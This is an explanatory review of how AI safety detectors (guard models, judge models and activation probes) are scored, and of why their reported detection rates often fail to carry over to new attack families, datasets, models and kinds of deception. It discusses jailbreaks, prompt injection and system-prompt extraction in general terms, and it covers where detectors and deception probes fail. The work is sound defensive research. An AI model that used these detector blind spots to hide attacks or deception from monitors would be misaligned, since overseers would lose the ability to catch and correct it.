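# Limits of classifier and detector results in AI safety testing

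## How detectors work and how they are scored

In AI safety testing, a detector is any system that scores an input, output or transcript for some unwanted property and flags it if the score passes a cut-off. The AI systems under test are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code or act on a user's behalf. Developers run detectors on live traffic to stop people from getting dangerous help. Evaluators run them on test transcripts to count how often a model did something it should not have done. Both groups choose a detector largely by the published percentages of attacks it catches and ordinary prompts it wrongly flags. Those percentages depend on the attacks, harmless cases and cut-off used to measure them, and it is often unclear how far they hold when one of these changes.

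### Guard models, judge models and activation probes

A guard model is a separate text classifier that screens a language model's inputs and outputs. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built an early one by further training a seven-billion-parameter language model on labelled prompts and responses. The guard model's input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with a description of each, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the AI's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. It outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", and adds codes for the violated categories after "unsafe". Because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score.

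Newer guard models offer other kinds of output. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. An operator can count such content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), which amounts to choosing between two thresholds. Another variant classifies each token as the AI writes it, so the operator can cut an answer off partway through.

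A judge model is a language model prompted to decide whether a text or transcript has the unwanted property. It needs no special training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, define the judge as a function that takes a text and a definition of safety and returns SAFE or UNSAFE. They have the judge first identify the category and severity of harm in the text, then apply the definition to them. Under their standard policy, a neutral remark about historical discrimination against women belongs to the category "violence and hate" but has low severity, so the right answer is SAFE. A judge can go wrong at either step, and the verdict alone does not show which step failed.

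Judges and guards overlap. Llama Guard also takes a written policy as input, and Alloula and colleagues include safety-tuned classifiers among their judges. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) distinguishes the two mainly by their strengths. It describes general-purpose judges as flexible and able to explain their assessments but sensitive to prompting, and dedicated guards as efficient. For a judge, the prompt is part of the detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompted classifier as one prompt paired with one language model, so a reworded prompt makes a new detector that needs its own test.

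Judge models often return a verdict without a score, which leaves no threshold to adjust. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) obtains a score by supplying two continuations of the prompt, one that calls the interaction high-stakes and one that calls it low-stakes. The score is *L*₁/(*L*₁ + *L*₀), where *L*₁ and *L*₀ are the likelihoods the model assigns to the high-stakes and low-stakes continuations, respectively.

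An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token it processes. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations, but they require access to the model's internals, which an outside customer of a closed model does not have. Some developers combine probes with other kinds of detectors. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe classifies the cases with very low or very high scores and passes the rest to a language model that needs more computation.

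### Building an activation probe

Building a detector starts with labelled examples, some with the unwanted property (label 1) and some without it (label 0). Examples of attacks on AI systems are fairly easy to find. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pools existing datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts. Researchers have no comparable stock of known cases of deception, so they tend to create them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factual statement twice as the model's supposed answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The label records which instruction preceded the statement. The paper leaves out the last five tokens of the answer because the probe could otherwise learn to tell true sentences from false ones. For example, a sentence about the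 blue whale breaks off before it becomes clear whether the animal is the largest or the smallest.

Next the builder runs every example through the language model and saves the activations from one layer. The choice of layer is partly convention and partly trial and error. Fomin's main classifier uses the last of a model's 32 layers, while McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 after testing candidates on their training data. A text of *n* tokens yields *n* lists of numbers, which the builder must reduce to one score. Fomin keeps only the activations at the last token of the user's message, and Natarajan and colleagues average over the answer. Other designs use the highest-scoring token or learned weights for each token. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document. Using the highest-scoring token avoids this, but then one alarming word in an innocent document can trigger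 a flag.

Training is ordinary logistic regression. Write **x** for the resulting list of activations. The probe has one weight for each number in **x**, collected in **w**, and a constant *b*, and its score is

*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training procedure looks for the **w** and *b* that minimise the sum, over all examples with label *ℓ*, of

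−[*ℓ* log *p* + (1 − *ℓ*) log(1 − *p*)],

usually with a small penalty on large weights. This sum grows fastest when the probe gives a confident score to the wrong side. After training, scoring a new text takes one multiplication of its activations by the weights, and the operator flags the text if *p* exceeds the threshold.

The training procedure finds a direction in activation space that separates one group of examples from the other, without any information about why the builder grouped them that way. If the attacks in the training set are also longer than the harmless prompts, or come from a different website, those differences can help separate the groups too.

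### What a flag refers to

People use "unsafe" to mean at least five different things, and a detector for one may be of little use for another.

An attack prompt is an input that uses some technique to make an AI system misbehave. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which wraps a forbidden request in role play, odd formatting or a string of meaningless characters so that the model does not refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the AI system processes while working for someone else. Attacks that use the same technique form an attack family. A harmful request needs no technique, so a plain question about how to obtain a gun illegally counts as one. Fomin labels harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract hidden system information as "malicious", so a single detection rate over his data covers all four.

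A detector can be right to flag an attack prompt even if the attack would have failed because the model refused or gave a useless answer. The number of flagged attacks therefore doesn't show how many harmful outputs were prevented. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) interpret their detection rates only as the share of attack prompts found. They do so because they checked the labels from two benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm.

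*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) treats prompt moderation and response moderation as separate tasks. A safe prompt can get an unsafe response. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. Harmful answers also need a careful definition, because a model can decline a request and still give the harmful information. One of the judge prompts in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) therefore counts a response as a refusal only if the model declines and does not provide that information.

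False statements and strategic deception only partly overlap. A model may state a falsehood because its training data were wrong or out of date, or because it made something up to fill a gap. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes it from error, invention, and statements that a model knows to be false but makes without intending to deceive, as it might when writing fiction. A speaker can also deceive with partial or irrelevant truths, which even a perfect detector of false statements would miss.

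### Scoring seven prompts

Suppose a test contains three attacks and four harmless prompts. A detector scores the attacks 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the harmless prompts 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The base rate, the share of true cases in the population, is 3/7. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two attacks and the harmless prompt that scored 0.7.

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, recall or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 2/3. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1/4. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here also 2/3. Precision equals the detection rate in this example only because the number of flagged cases happens to equal the number of true cases.

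| Threshold | Scores flagged | Detection rate | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9, 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Raising the threshold from the midpoint to 0.75 removes the false alarm without missing any more attacks, and lowering it to 0.35 catches the remaining attack without adding a false alarm. The midpoint is therefore the worst of the three settings here, although it looks like the natural choice. Papers on guard models often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 0.80 at the 0.75 threshold, 0.67 at the midpoint and 0.86 at 0.35.

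AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic", summarises the scores without any threshold. The receiver operating characteristic is the curve that plots detection rate against FPR as the threshold moves from high to low. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), a paper about medical imaging, interprets the area more simply as the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example there are 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The attacks at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all four harmless prompts, and the attack at 0.4 scores higher than all but the one at 0.7. AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

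AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* shows three curves with different shapes but the same area, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate at the threshold an operator uses.

Precision depends on the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts in the test. If the test contained ten copies of each harmless prompt, the detection rate, the FPR and AUROC would stay the same, but precision at a threshold of 0.5 would fall from 2/3 to 2/12, because the detector would flag ten harmless prompts along with the two attacks.

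The better thresholds in the example were easy to pick because all the scores and answers were known. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand, using other data. The usual method, which Tehabsim and colleagues write out formally, is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate (FPR) α and set the threshold so that a share α of a set of harmless prompts scores above it. With α at 1% and 1,000 prompts, about ten score above the threshold. The FPR that the operator then measures on another harmless population is the realised FPR, which may or may not be close to α. Many papers call this procedure calibration, but that word also means the agreement between a detector's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. "Threshold setting" is therefore a clearer term for the procedure, and "probability calibration" for the agreement.

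### When a published score applies elsewhere

Medicine has used these metrics for much longer than AI safety has. The usual view there, which *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* restates, is that sensitivity and specificity (one minus the FPR) are fairly stable properties of a test, while predictive values, the medical counterpart of precision, vary with how common the disease is. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* names the assumption behind the stability: nothing except the patient's true status affects the test result. For a jailbreak detector, this would mean that every attack has the same chance of a flag as every other attack, and every harmless prompt the same chance as every other harmless prompt. That seems hard to believe of a category that contains both strings of gibberish and polite role play. A published score therefore needs several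 things to hold before it applies to a new setting:

1. The attacks are similar, both in kind and in proportion. A detection rate is an average over the attacks in the test. If a detector catches all of 80 attacks from one family and none of 20 from another, its rate is 80%; with the proportions reversed, the same detector has a rate of 20%. For a family that the test did not include, the published rate gives no direct evidence.

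2. The harmless cases are similar. The FPR is an average too, over whatever ordinary prompts the testers collected. A company whose customers are nurses or security engineers will see many innocent questions about overdoses or malware, and a test on trivia questions gives it little idea of how many of them the detector would flag.

3. The threshold behaves in the same way. Copying the number is not enough, since the scores themselves can shift. If every score in the seven-prompt example were half as large, AUROC would still be 11/12, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

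4. The base rate is known, at least roughly. Detection rate and FPR do not determine precision without it, and test sets often contain far more attacks than real traffic does.

5. The labels mean what the reader takes them to mean. "Unsafe" may cover a question about wine under one policy and not under another, and "deceptive" may record only which instruction a model received, with no evidence of its intent. More test data with the same labels will not expose a mismatch of this kind, because a detector that reproduces the labels exactly gets a perfect score whatever they record.

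## Whether detection carries over to new kinds of attack

Attackers keep changing their methods, so developers want to know how well a detector will work on attacks that weren't in its training data. Researchers test this in several ways, and some of the tests are much harder than others.

The easiest test uses new examples from a dataset that also supplied the training data. The usual method is cross-validation, in which the builder shuffles the data, divides it into, say, five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. A harder test uses a dataset that played no role in training, usually one built by other people, with its own format and topics. A still harder test uses a new family of attacks, such as role play when the training data covered only other techniques. The hardest test is an attacker who adapts to the detector. Even good results on published attacks do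 not limit how often such an attacker could succeed.

This order holds only if each test keeps the difficulties of the milder ones, and often it does not. A test on a held-out attack family may be easier than a test on familiar attacks from a new source if its examples come from the same collection as the training data. A test set described as "held-out" can also share a source with the training data. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), half of the 200 "held-out" test prompts come from the same collection of jailbreaks found in the wild that supplied the training jailbreaks. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports error rates close to zero when its best detector moves from four areas of use, such as coding and shopping, to four others, such as messaging and social media. All eight areas belong to one benchmark, so this is a fairly mild test.

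Even within one attack family, new examples can be more similar to earlier ones than they appear. In the data for *Beyond AUROC*, the published prompts for one family all contained the same request and differed mainly in the characters added after it. The researchers therefore built a version with 850 different requests to check whether detection depended on that one request.

### Holding out whole datasets

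Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much the choice between the two milder tests matters. He pooled 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The harmless ones include general questions and corporate emails. He trained linear probes on the activations of four language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains a probe on every dataset except one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a larger one with the same task, so there were 17 rounds. He also ran ordinary fivefold cross-validation on the same data.

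| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, datasets held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two scores in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) A drop from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the harmless prompt scores higher in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as many.

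Some of this gap could come from pooling the scores. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and the pooled AUROC compares scores across probes even though a score of 0.7 may mean something different for each. Pooling is hard to avoid because AUROC is undefined for a dataset that contains only attacks or only harmless prompts. But six datasets contain both, so AUROC can be computed for each of them from a single probe's scores. On the Llama model, these AUROCs range from 0.655 to 0.994, so at least some of the failures occur without pooling.

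The results vary widely between datasets. Six datasets come with official test sets, so accuracy can be compared when the probe is trained with and without the rest of the same dataset, though on somewhat different samples. Without it, accuracy falls from 97.9% to 96.7% on safeguard and from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, but the probe catches 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second. It wrongly flags 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and 17.4% of the emails from the energy company Enron.

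A good result on one language model is also weak evidence of a good result on another. When InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions placed in tool output, is held out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detects 98.9% of it and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detects 0%. A larger model does not clearly help. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the rate is 28.7%, 64.8% or 100%, depending on the layer and on how Fomin represents the activations.

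Other papers also report that detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) moved two detectors between jailbreak datasets and found mean false-positive rates of 47% and 33%. Either rate would make a detector useless for most products.

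Detection sometimes carries over to new datasets. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector of hidden instructions that was trained on Enron emails and reached an AUROC of at least 0.9996 on Wikipedia articles and other unfamiliar documents. This test was easier than Fomin's because the researchers inserted the same kind of attack into every collection, so only the surrounding text was new, and because they cut each document to 100 words. They present the result as conditional on that length, since documents of other lengths need their own threshold.

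### Dataset shortcuts

One possible explanation for why a probe does so much better on new examples than on new datasets is that it relies partly on cues to where a prompt comes from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In these 11 datasets, which hold about 64,000 of the 105,000 prompts, the dataset determines the label.

A classifier could label about 94,450 of the benchmark's 105,034 prompts correctly, or 90%, without any information about what an attack is. It would only need to identify which dataset each prompt came from and answer with the more common label in that dataset. Those answers would be right for every prompt in the 11 single-label datasets, 95% of the prompts in a large dataset called BIPIA, and half to nine-tenths of the prompts in each of the others. The classifier would have no rule for prompts from a dataset outside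 the benchmark.

Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password, allows such a shortcut. Every prompt in it comes with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which contains a secret password that the model must not reveal. The benchmark has no harmless questions with that system prompt, so a probe can get these cases right from the system prompt alone, without using the user's message.

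To test whether the activations contain enough information for this, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. On the raw activations that the main probe uses, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. It was right 96.6% of the time on activations rewritten by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that turns the model's 4,096 activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Researchers call these numbers features and hope that each one represents a recognisable concept, such as toxic role play.

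The next step was to find out which features depend on particular datasets. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on all the data, and *w*ⱼ^(−*i*) its weight in a probe trained without dataset *i*. The coefficient retention of the feature is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ ( *w*ⱼ^(−*i*) / *w*ⱼ ),

the smallest share of its weight that the feature keeps when any one dataset is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and between 1.8 and 2.1 in every other round except one, where its weight is 0.06. Its retention is then 0.03. Fomin found a real feature with this value. It was active much more often in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, which looks like a good sign, but it lost 97% of its weight when jayavibhav was missing from the training data.

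He counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) are shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) are on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

A feature can also have low retention when it detects a real attack. If nearly all the password-extraction attacks are in one dataset, a feature that responds to password extraction will lose weight when that dataset is removed. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcut features, more than any other dataset he names, and it is also the benchmark's main source of extraction attacks. The metric does not distinguish an accident of formatting from a real sign of a rare attack.

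A more serious problem for the shortcut explanation is that removing all 14 shortcut features barely changed mean AUROC on the datasets with both labels, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carry much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap. Single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap either, because 12.5 points of it remain on the datasets with both labels, even when the imbalanced BIPIA dataset is excluded.

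He tried seven standard remedies, and none came near to closing the gap. The changes in aggregate performance on held-out datasets were small:

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight (strong version) | −1.0 |
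| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight (weak version) | −0.5 |
| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The reweighting and balancing methods probably fail because they change how much each prompt counts but cannot supply the missing cases, such as harmless questions with Mosscap's system prompt. The other three methods try to remove information about the dataset, which works only if that information is separate from the information about attacks.

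Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks, though he does not regard his results as proof of a causal link. Removing the dataset directions lowered performance by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from the specific directions removed. The effect on individual datasets was much larger. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin tuned the remedies only to a reasonable extent, so one of them might do more with better tuning.

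### Guard models, a judge and a probe by attack category

Fomin also compared his probe with several existing detectors on each category of attack. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 are guard models from Meta. ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2 are small text classifiers trained to detect prompt injection. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B, instructed to answer SAFE or UNSAFE. The probe appears three times because Fomin set its threshold to match the false-positive rate of Prompt Guard, then Llama Guard, then the judge. All figures are percentages, and a dash means there is no separate result.

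| Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Attacks in tool output | Extraction | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | – | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Probe | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | – | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Probe | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 87.9 | 54.1 | 3.0 |
| Judge | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 31.8 | 4.4 |
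| Probe | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 94.5 | 63.4 | 4.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 8.0 | – | 100.0 | 4.2 |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8 | 96.6 | >99.9 | – | 100.0 | 82.4 |

Llama Guard catches nearly all harmful requests but few extraction attempts, while Prompt Guard catches every extraction attempt but only about a third of harmful requests. This is partly because the developers built them for different purposes. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, and a request for a password contains none. Either model's average could mislead an operator who needs protection against both kinds of attack.

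ProtectAI and Deepset are both injection detectors built on the same base model, but they fail in opposite ways. Deepset catches almost everything, but it also flags 82.4% of harmless prompts, so it is only a little better than flagging every prompt. ProtectAI flags a tolerable 4.2% of harmless prompts and catches no harmful requests. That may be correct for an injection detector, because a plain harmful request is not an injection. However, ProtectAI also catches only 8% of indirect injections, which an injection detector should catch.

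The probe does much better than Llama Guard and the judge on indirect injection, but worse than both on harmful requests. In his introduction, Fomin claims that the probe also beats Prompt Guard on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates, but in his own figures Prompt Guard is ahead, 37.3% to 20.5%. At that strict setting, the probe beats Prompt Guard only on harmful requests.

The comparison is also slightly uneven in other ways. The probe was trained on data from the rest of the benchmark, while the other detectors were used as published. The probe's thresholds were also matched on the same harmless datasets used to calculate the reported rate, which an operator could not do in advance. The judge's row shows results for only one prompt, and other wordings give very different rates.

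### Whether similarity to the training attacks predicts success

Evidence is mixed on whether detectors catch new attacks that resemble the ones in their training data. If they reliably did, resemblance would help predict which new attacks a detector will catch.

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained jailbreak detectors with one type of jailbreak held out at a time. They had 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts from one collection, plus 78 jailbreaks from another. Few of the jailbreaks had a type label, so they trained classifiers on the labelled ones and used them to label the rest. They then held out each of the five types that had enough examples. The detector was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

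When the training data included every type of jailbreak, the detector caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on average. When types were held out of training, it caught 100% of each of two types that claim special powers or access for the model, 96% of a related type that simulates a jailbreak, 96% of role play, and 92% of appeals to ethics. The first three types belong to the same broader group, so similar types remained in the training data each time. Appeals to ethics have no such similar types, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that a more distinct strategy is less likely to be detected.

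That may well be right, but a difference of four to eight points between five types is weak evidence for it. The labelled data contained only ten ethical appeals. The classifiers that assigned the types were right a little more than 80% of the time, so some jailbreaks of the "unseen" type probably stayed in the training data under another label. Nearly all the prompts also came from one collection, so the test doesn't show whether detection carries over to prompts from a new source. The results by type don't include false-positive rates.

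Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, changed the source and found much larger losses. They split 43,523 prompts from nine public sources in two ways, first at random and then with four sources for training and the other five for testing. The second test set has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones. F1 is nearly worthless on such a set, because a detector that flags everything scores 0.985. An older version of Prompt Guard, which flagged all 100 harmless prompts, scored 0.984. Detection rates are more informative:

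| Detector | Random split | Sources held out |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word counts | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| LightGBM (decision trees on word and character counts) | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Random forest | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 97.1% | 66.5% |

The first three detectors depend on particular words and strings of characters. A word that never occurred in training has no weight, so these detectors have little evidence for recognizing an attack in unfamiliar language, and they often miss it with high confidence. The two language models do better but still lose a third to a half of their detection rate.

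These losses reflect both a change of source and, to some extent, a change in what counts as "malicious". The training sources are mostly jailbreaks, while the test sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, which Fomin classes as plain harmful requests. A detector that has learned to spot elaborate framing will find none in a direct question about something forbidden.

Majhi and colleagues also report that Gemma reached an F1 of 0.997 on this test set after training on the random split, compared with 0.795 when the sources were held out. The higher score is less impressive than it seems, because the random split would have put about 70% of the test prompts into the training data. The same doubt applies to their best result, a 97.5% detection rate for the small model Mamba-130M. They used one trained copy for both tests, so it had probably been trained on the five "unseen" sources.

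Fomin also held out whole categories, which tests more directly whether training on similar attacks helps. If it does, removing every dataset in a category should hurt accuracy much more than removing one. This happened for harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both AdvBench and HarmBench were missing. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the additional loss was one point or less, so the other datasets in the same category had hardly helped. Detection on LLMail even improved by 9.9 points when the two other sets of indirect injections were also removed. Attacks in the same category can therefore have little in common that a probe can use.

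Detection also sometimes carries over to attacks that look quite different. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts parts of the language model so that it rejects attacks, rather than adding a separate detector. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when trained on three attack families. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from held-out families with no false positives. However, all four families aim to make a model reveal its system prompt, so they may share the features the detector relies on. The harmless prompts in the test also came from the same pool as those in training.

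*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) tested detectors on outputs from language models other than the ones they were trained on, which is a different kind of change from a new attack family. Between two closely related Qwen models, the AUROC was 0.95, as one would expect. But a detector trained on Qwen outputs scored 0.52 on Gemma outputs, and one trained on Gemma outputs scored 0.60 on Qwen outputs. If this eight-point difference is more than noise, the similarity between the models cannot explain it, because similarity is the same in both directions.

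The larger problem is that attacks can be similar in technique, wording, purpose or source. Once the results are known, one can usually find a sense in which the detected attacks were similar and the missed ones were not. To be useful, the rule needs a measure of similarity that is chosen first and then used to predict detection rates. Hawkins and colleagues describe ethical appeals as the most distinct type but give no measurement to support this.

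For now, the spread of a detector's results across held-out attacks is probably a better guide to how well it will detect new attacks than a judgement about how closely they resemble known ones. That spread can be very wide. On Fomin's six malicious-only datasets, the Llama probe's detection rate ranges from 42.8% to 98.9%. For models that accept images as well as text, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for one existing detector on one attack and 0.36 on another. At 0.36, attacks usually score lower than harmless inputs, so reversing the detector's scores would work better on that attack.

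## Whether deception detection carries over to new domains

Deception detectors depend on transfer even more than attack detectors do. Most of the lies in their training data are lies that researchers instructed a model to tell, but developers worry more about lies that nobody asked for. The training is useful only if a probe trained on instructed lies can also detect uninstructed ones.

### From instructed lies to other lies

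Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on four sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The study used three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers. For the instructed lies, the model answered factual questions once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to give a false answer. In the role-play dataset, it played characters who deceive. In the third, called MASK, its stated answer contradicted what it appeared to believe. (Kumar credits this dataset to Zheng and colleagues. It is not the better-known MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues, which other studies use.)

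Kumar trained a separate linear probe for each dataset and model size, using the activations at the last token of the answer. On new examples from the same dataset, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.982, and the probes for instructed lies reached at least 0.998. The scores on the other datasets were much lower:

| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
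| Instructed lies → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK → role play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Many of these scores are below 0.5, which means the detector tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. At 0.147, it does so in 85.3% of pairs. Reversing the detector's output would raise that score to 0.853, but an operator would need labelled lies of the new kind to know that this was necessary. On the 12B model, the same training and test data give 0.753 without reversal. Reversing the output would also ruin the detection of instructed lies.

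A probe's scores reverse when a feature it relies on accompanies lying in one dataset and honesty in another. In the examples Kumar prints, the instructed lies tend to be chatty, with openings such as "Absolutely!", and the honest answers are plainer. A probe that relied on chattiness would rank answers backwards in a dataset where the honest ones were chattier. Kumar suspects that the probes use such stylistic cues but did not isolate them.

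Kumar also concludes that kinds of deception grow further apart as models get larger. The table supports this only weakly, because the average of the six scores rises slightly across the three smaller models, from 0.532 to 0.545 to 0.575, and falls only in the largest, to 0.418.

The choice of layer could be part of the problem, since each probe uses the layer that was best for its own training data. For the two larger models, Kumar retrained the probes at the best layer for the test data, and the average score fell by 0.048 and 0.028, which suggests that the choice of layer is not the cause. However, the averages before retraining (0.711 and 0.602) should match those in the table (0.575 and 0.418), and the paper does not explain the difference.

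Other studies find that transfer depends on how similar the two set-ups are. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used training pairs with different system prompts but identical answers. Four of its five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, a dataset with the same structure, but the best score on role play, where the deception is in the answer itself, was 0.706. A probe by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had reached 0.964 on role play with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the paper suggests that the higher score was due to the larger model. Kumar's probes for instructed lies do not improve with model size, although the two role-play datasets differ.

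A detector that transfers to a new domain can still produce many false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors trained on MASK missed few of the lies in another task, DolusChat. But on Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of the lies also flagged more than 30% of the truthful responses.

### Writing styles and varied training data

Kumar next kept the kind of lie fixed and changed only the writing style. As before, the system prompt instructed the model to answer honestly or to give a false answer, but it now also specified a style, such as writing like a pirate. Each of the eight styles had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers. Averaged over the styles, the probe for instructed lies scored 0.652 on the 1B model, 0.759 on 4B, 0.609 on 12B and 0.485 on 27B. On the 27B model, it scored no higher than 0.544 for any style.

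Kumar argues that the probes rely on small differences in tone between honest and false answers, which a style instruction overrides. In this account, larger models follow the instruction more faithfully, so more of the difference disappears. This fits the decline from 4B to 27B. By the same reasoning, though, the probes should work best on the 1B model, and they do worse there than on the 4B model.

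To test whether narrow training data was the cause, Kumar added answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data and tested new probes on the other four. The new probes averaged 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the training data alone caused the earlier collapse.

The data can't take all the credit, because the second experiment on the 27B model also used a different layer, 34 instead of 27. At that layer, a probe without the extra styles already does well. These are the averages on the four unseen styles:

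| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

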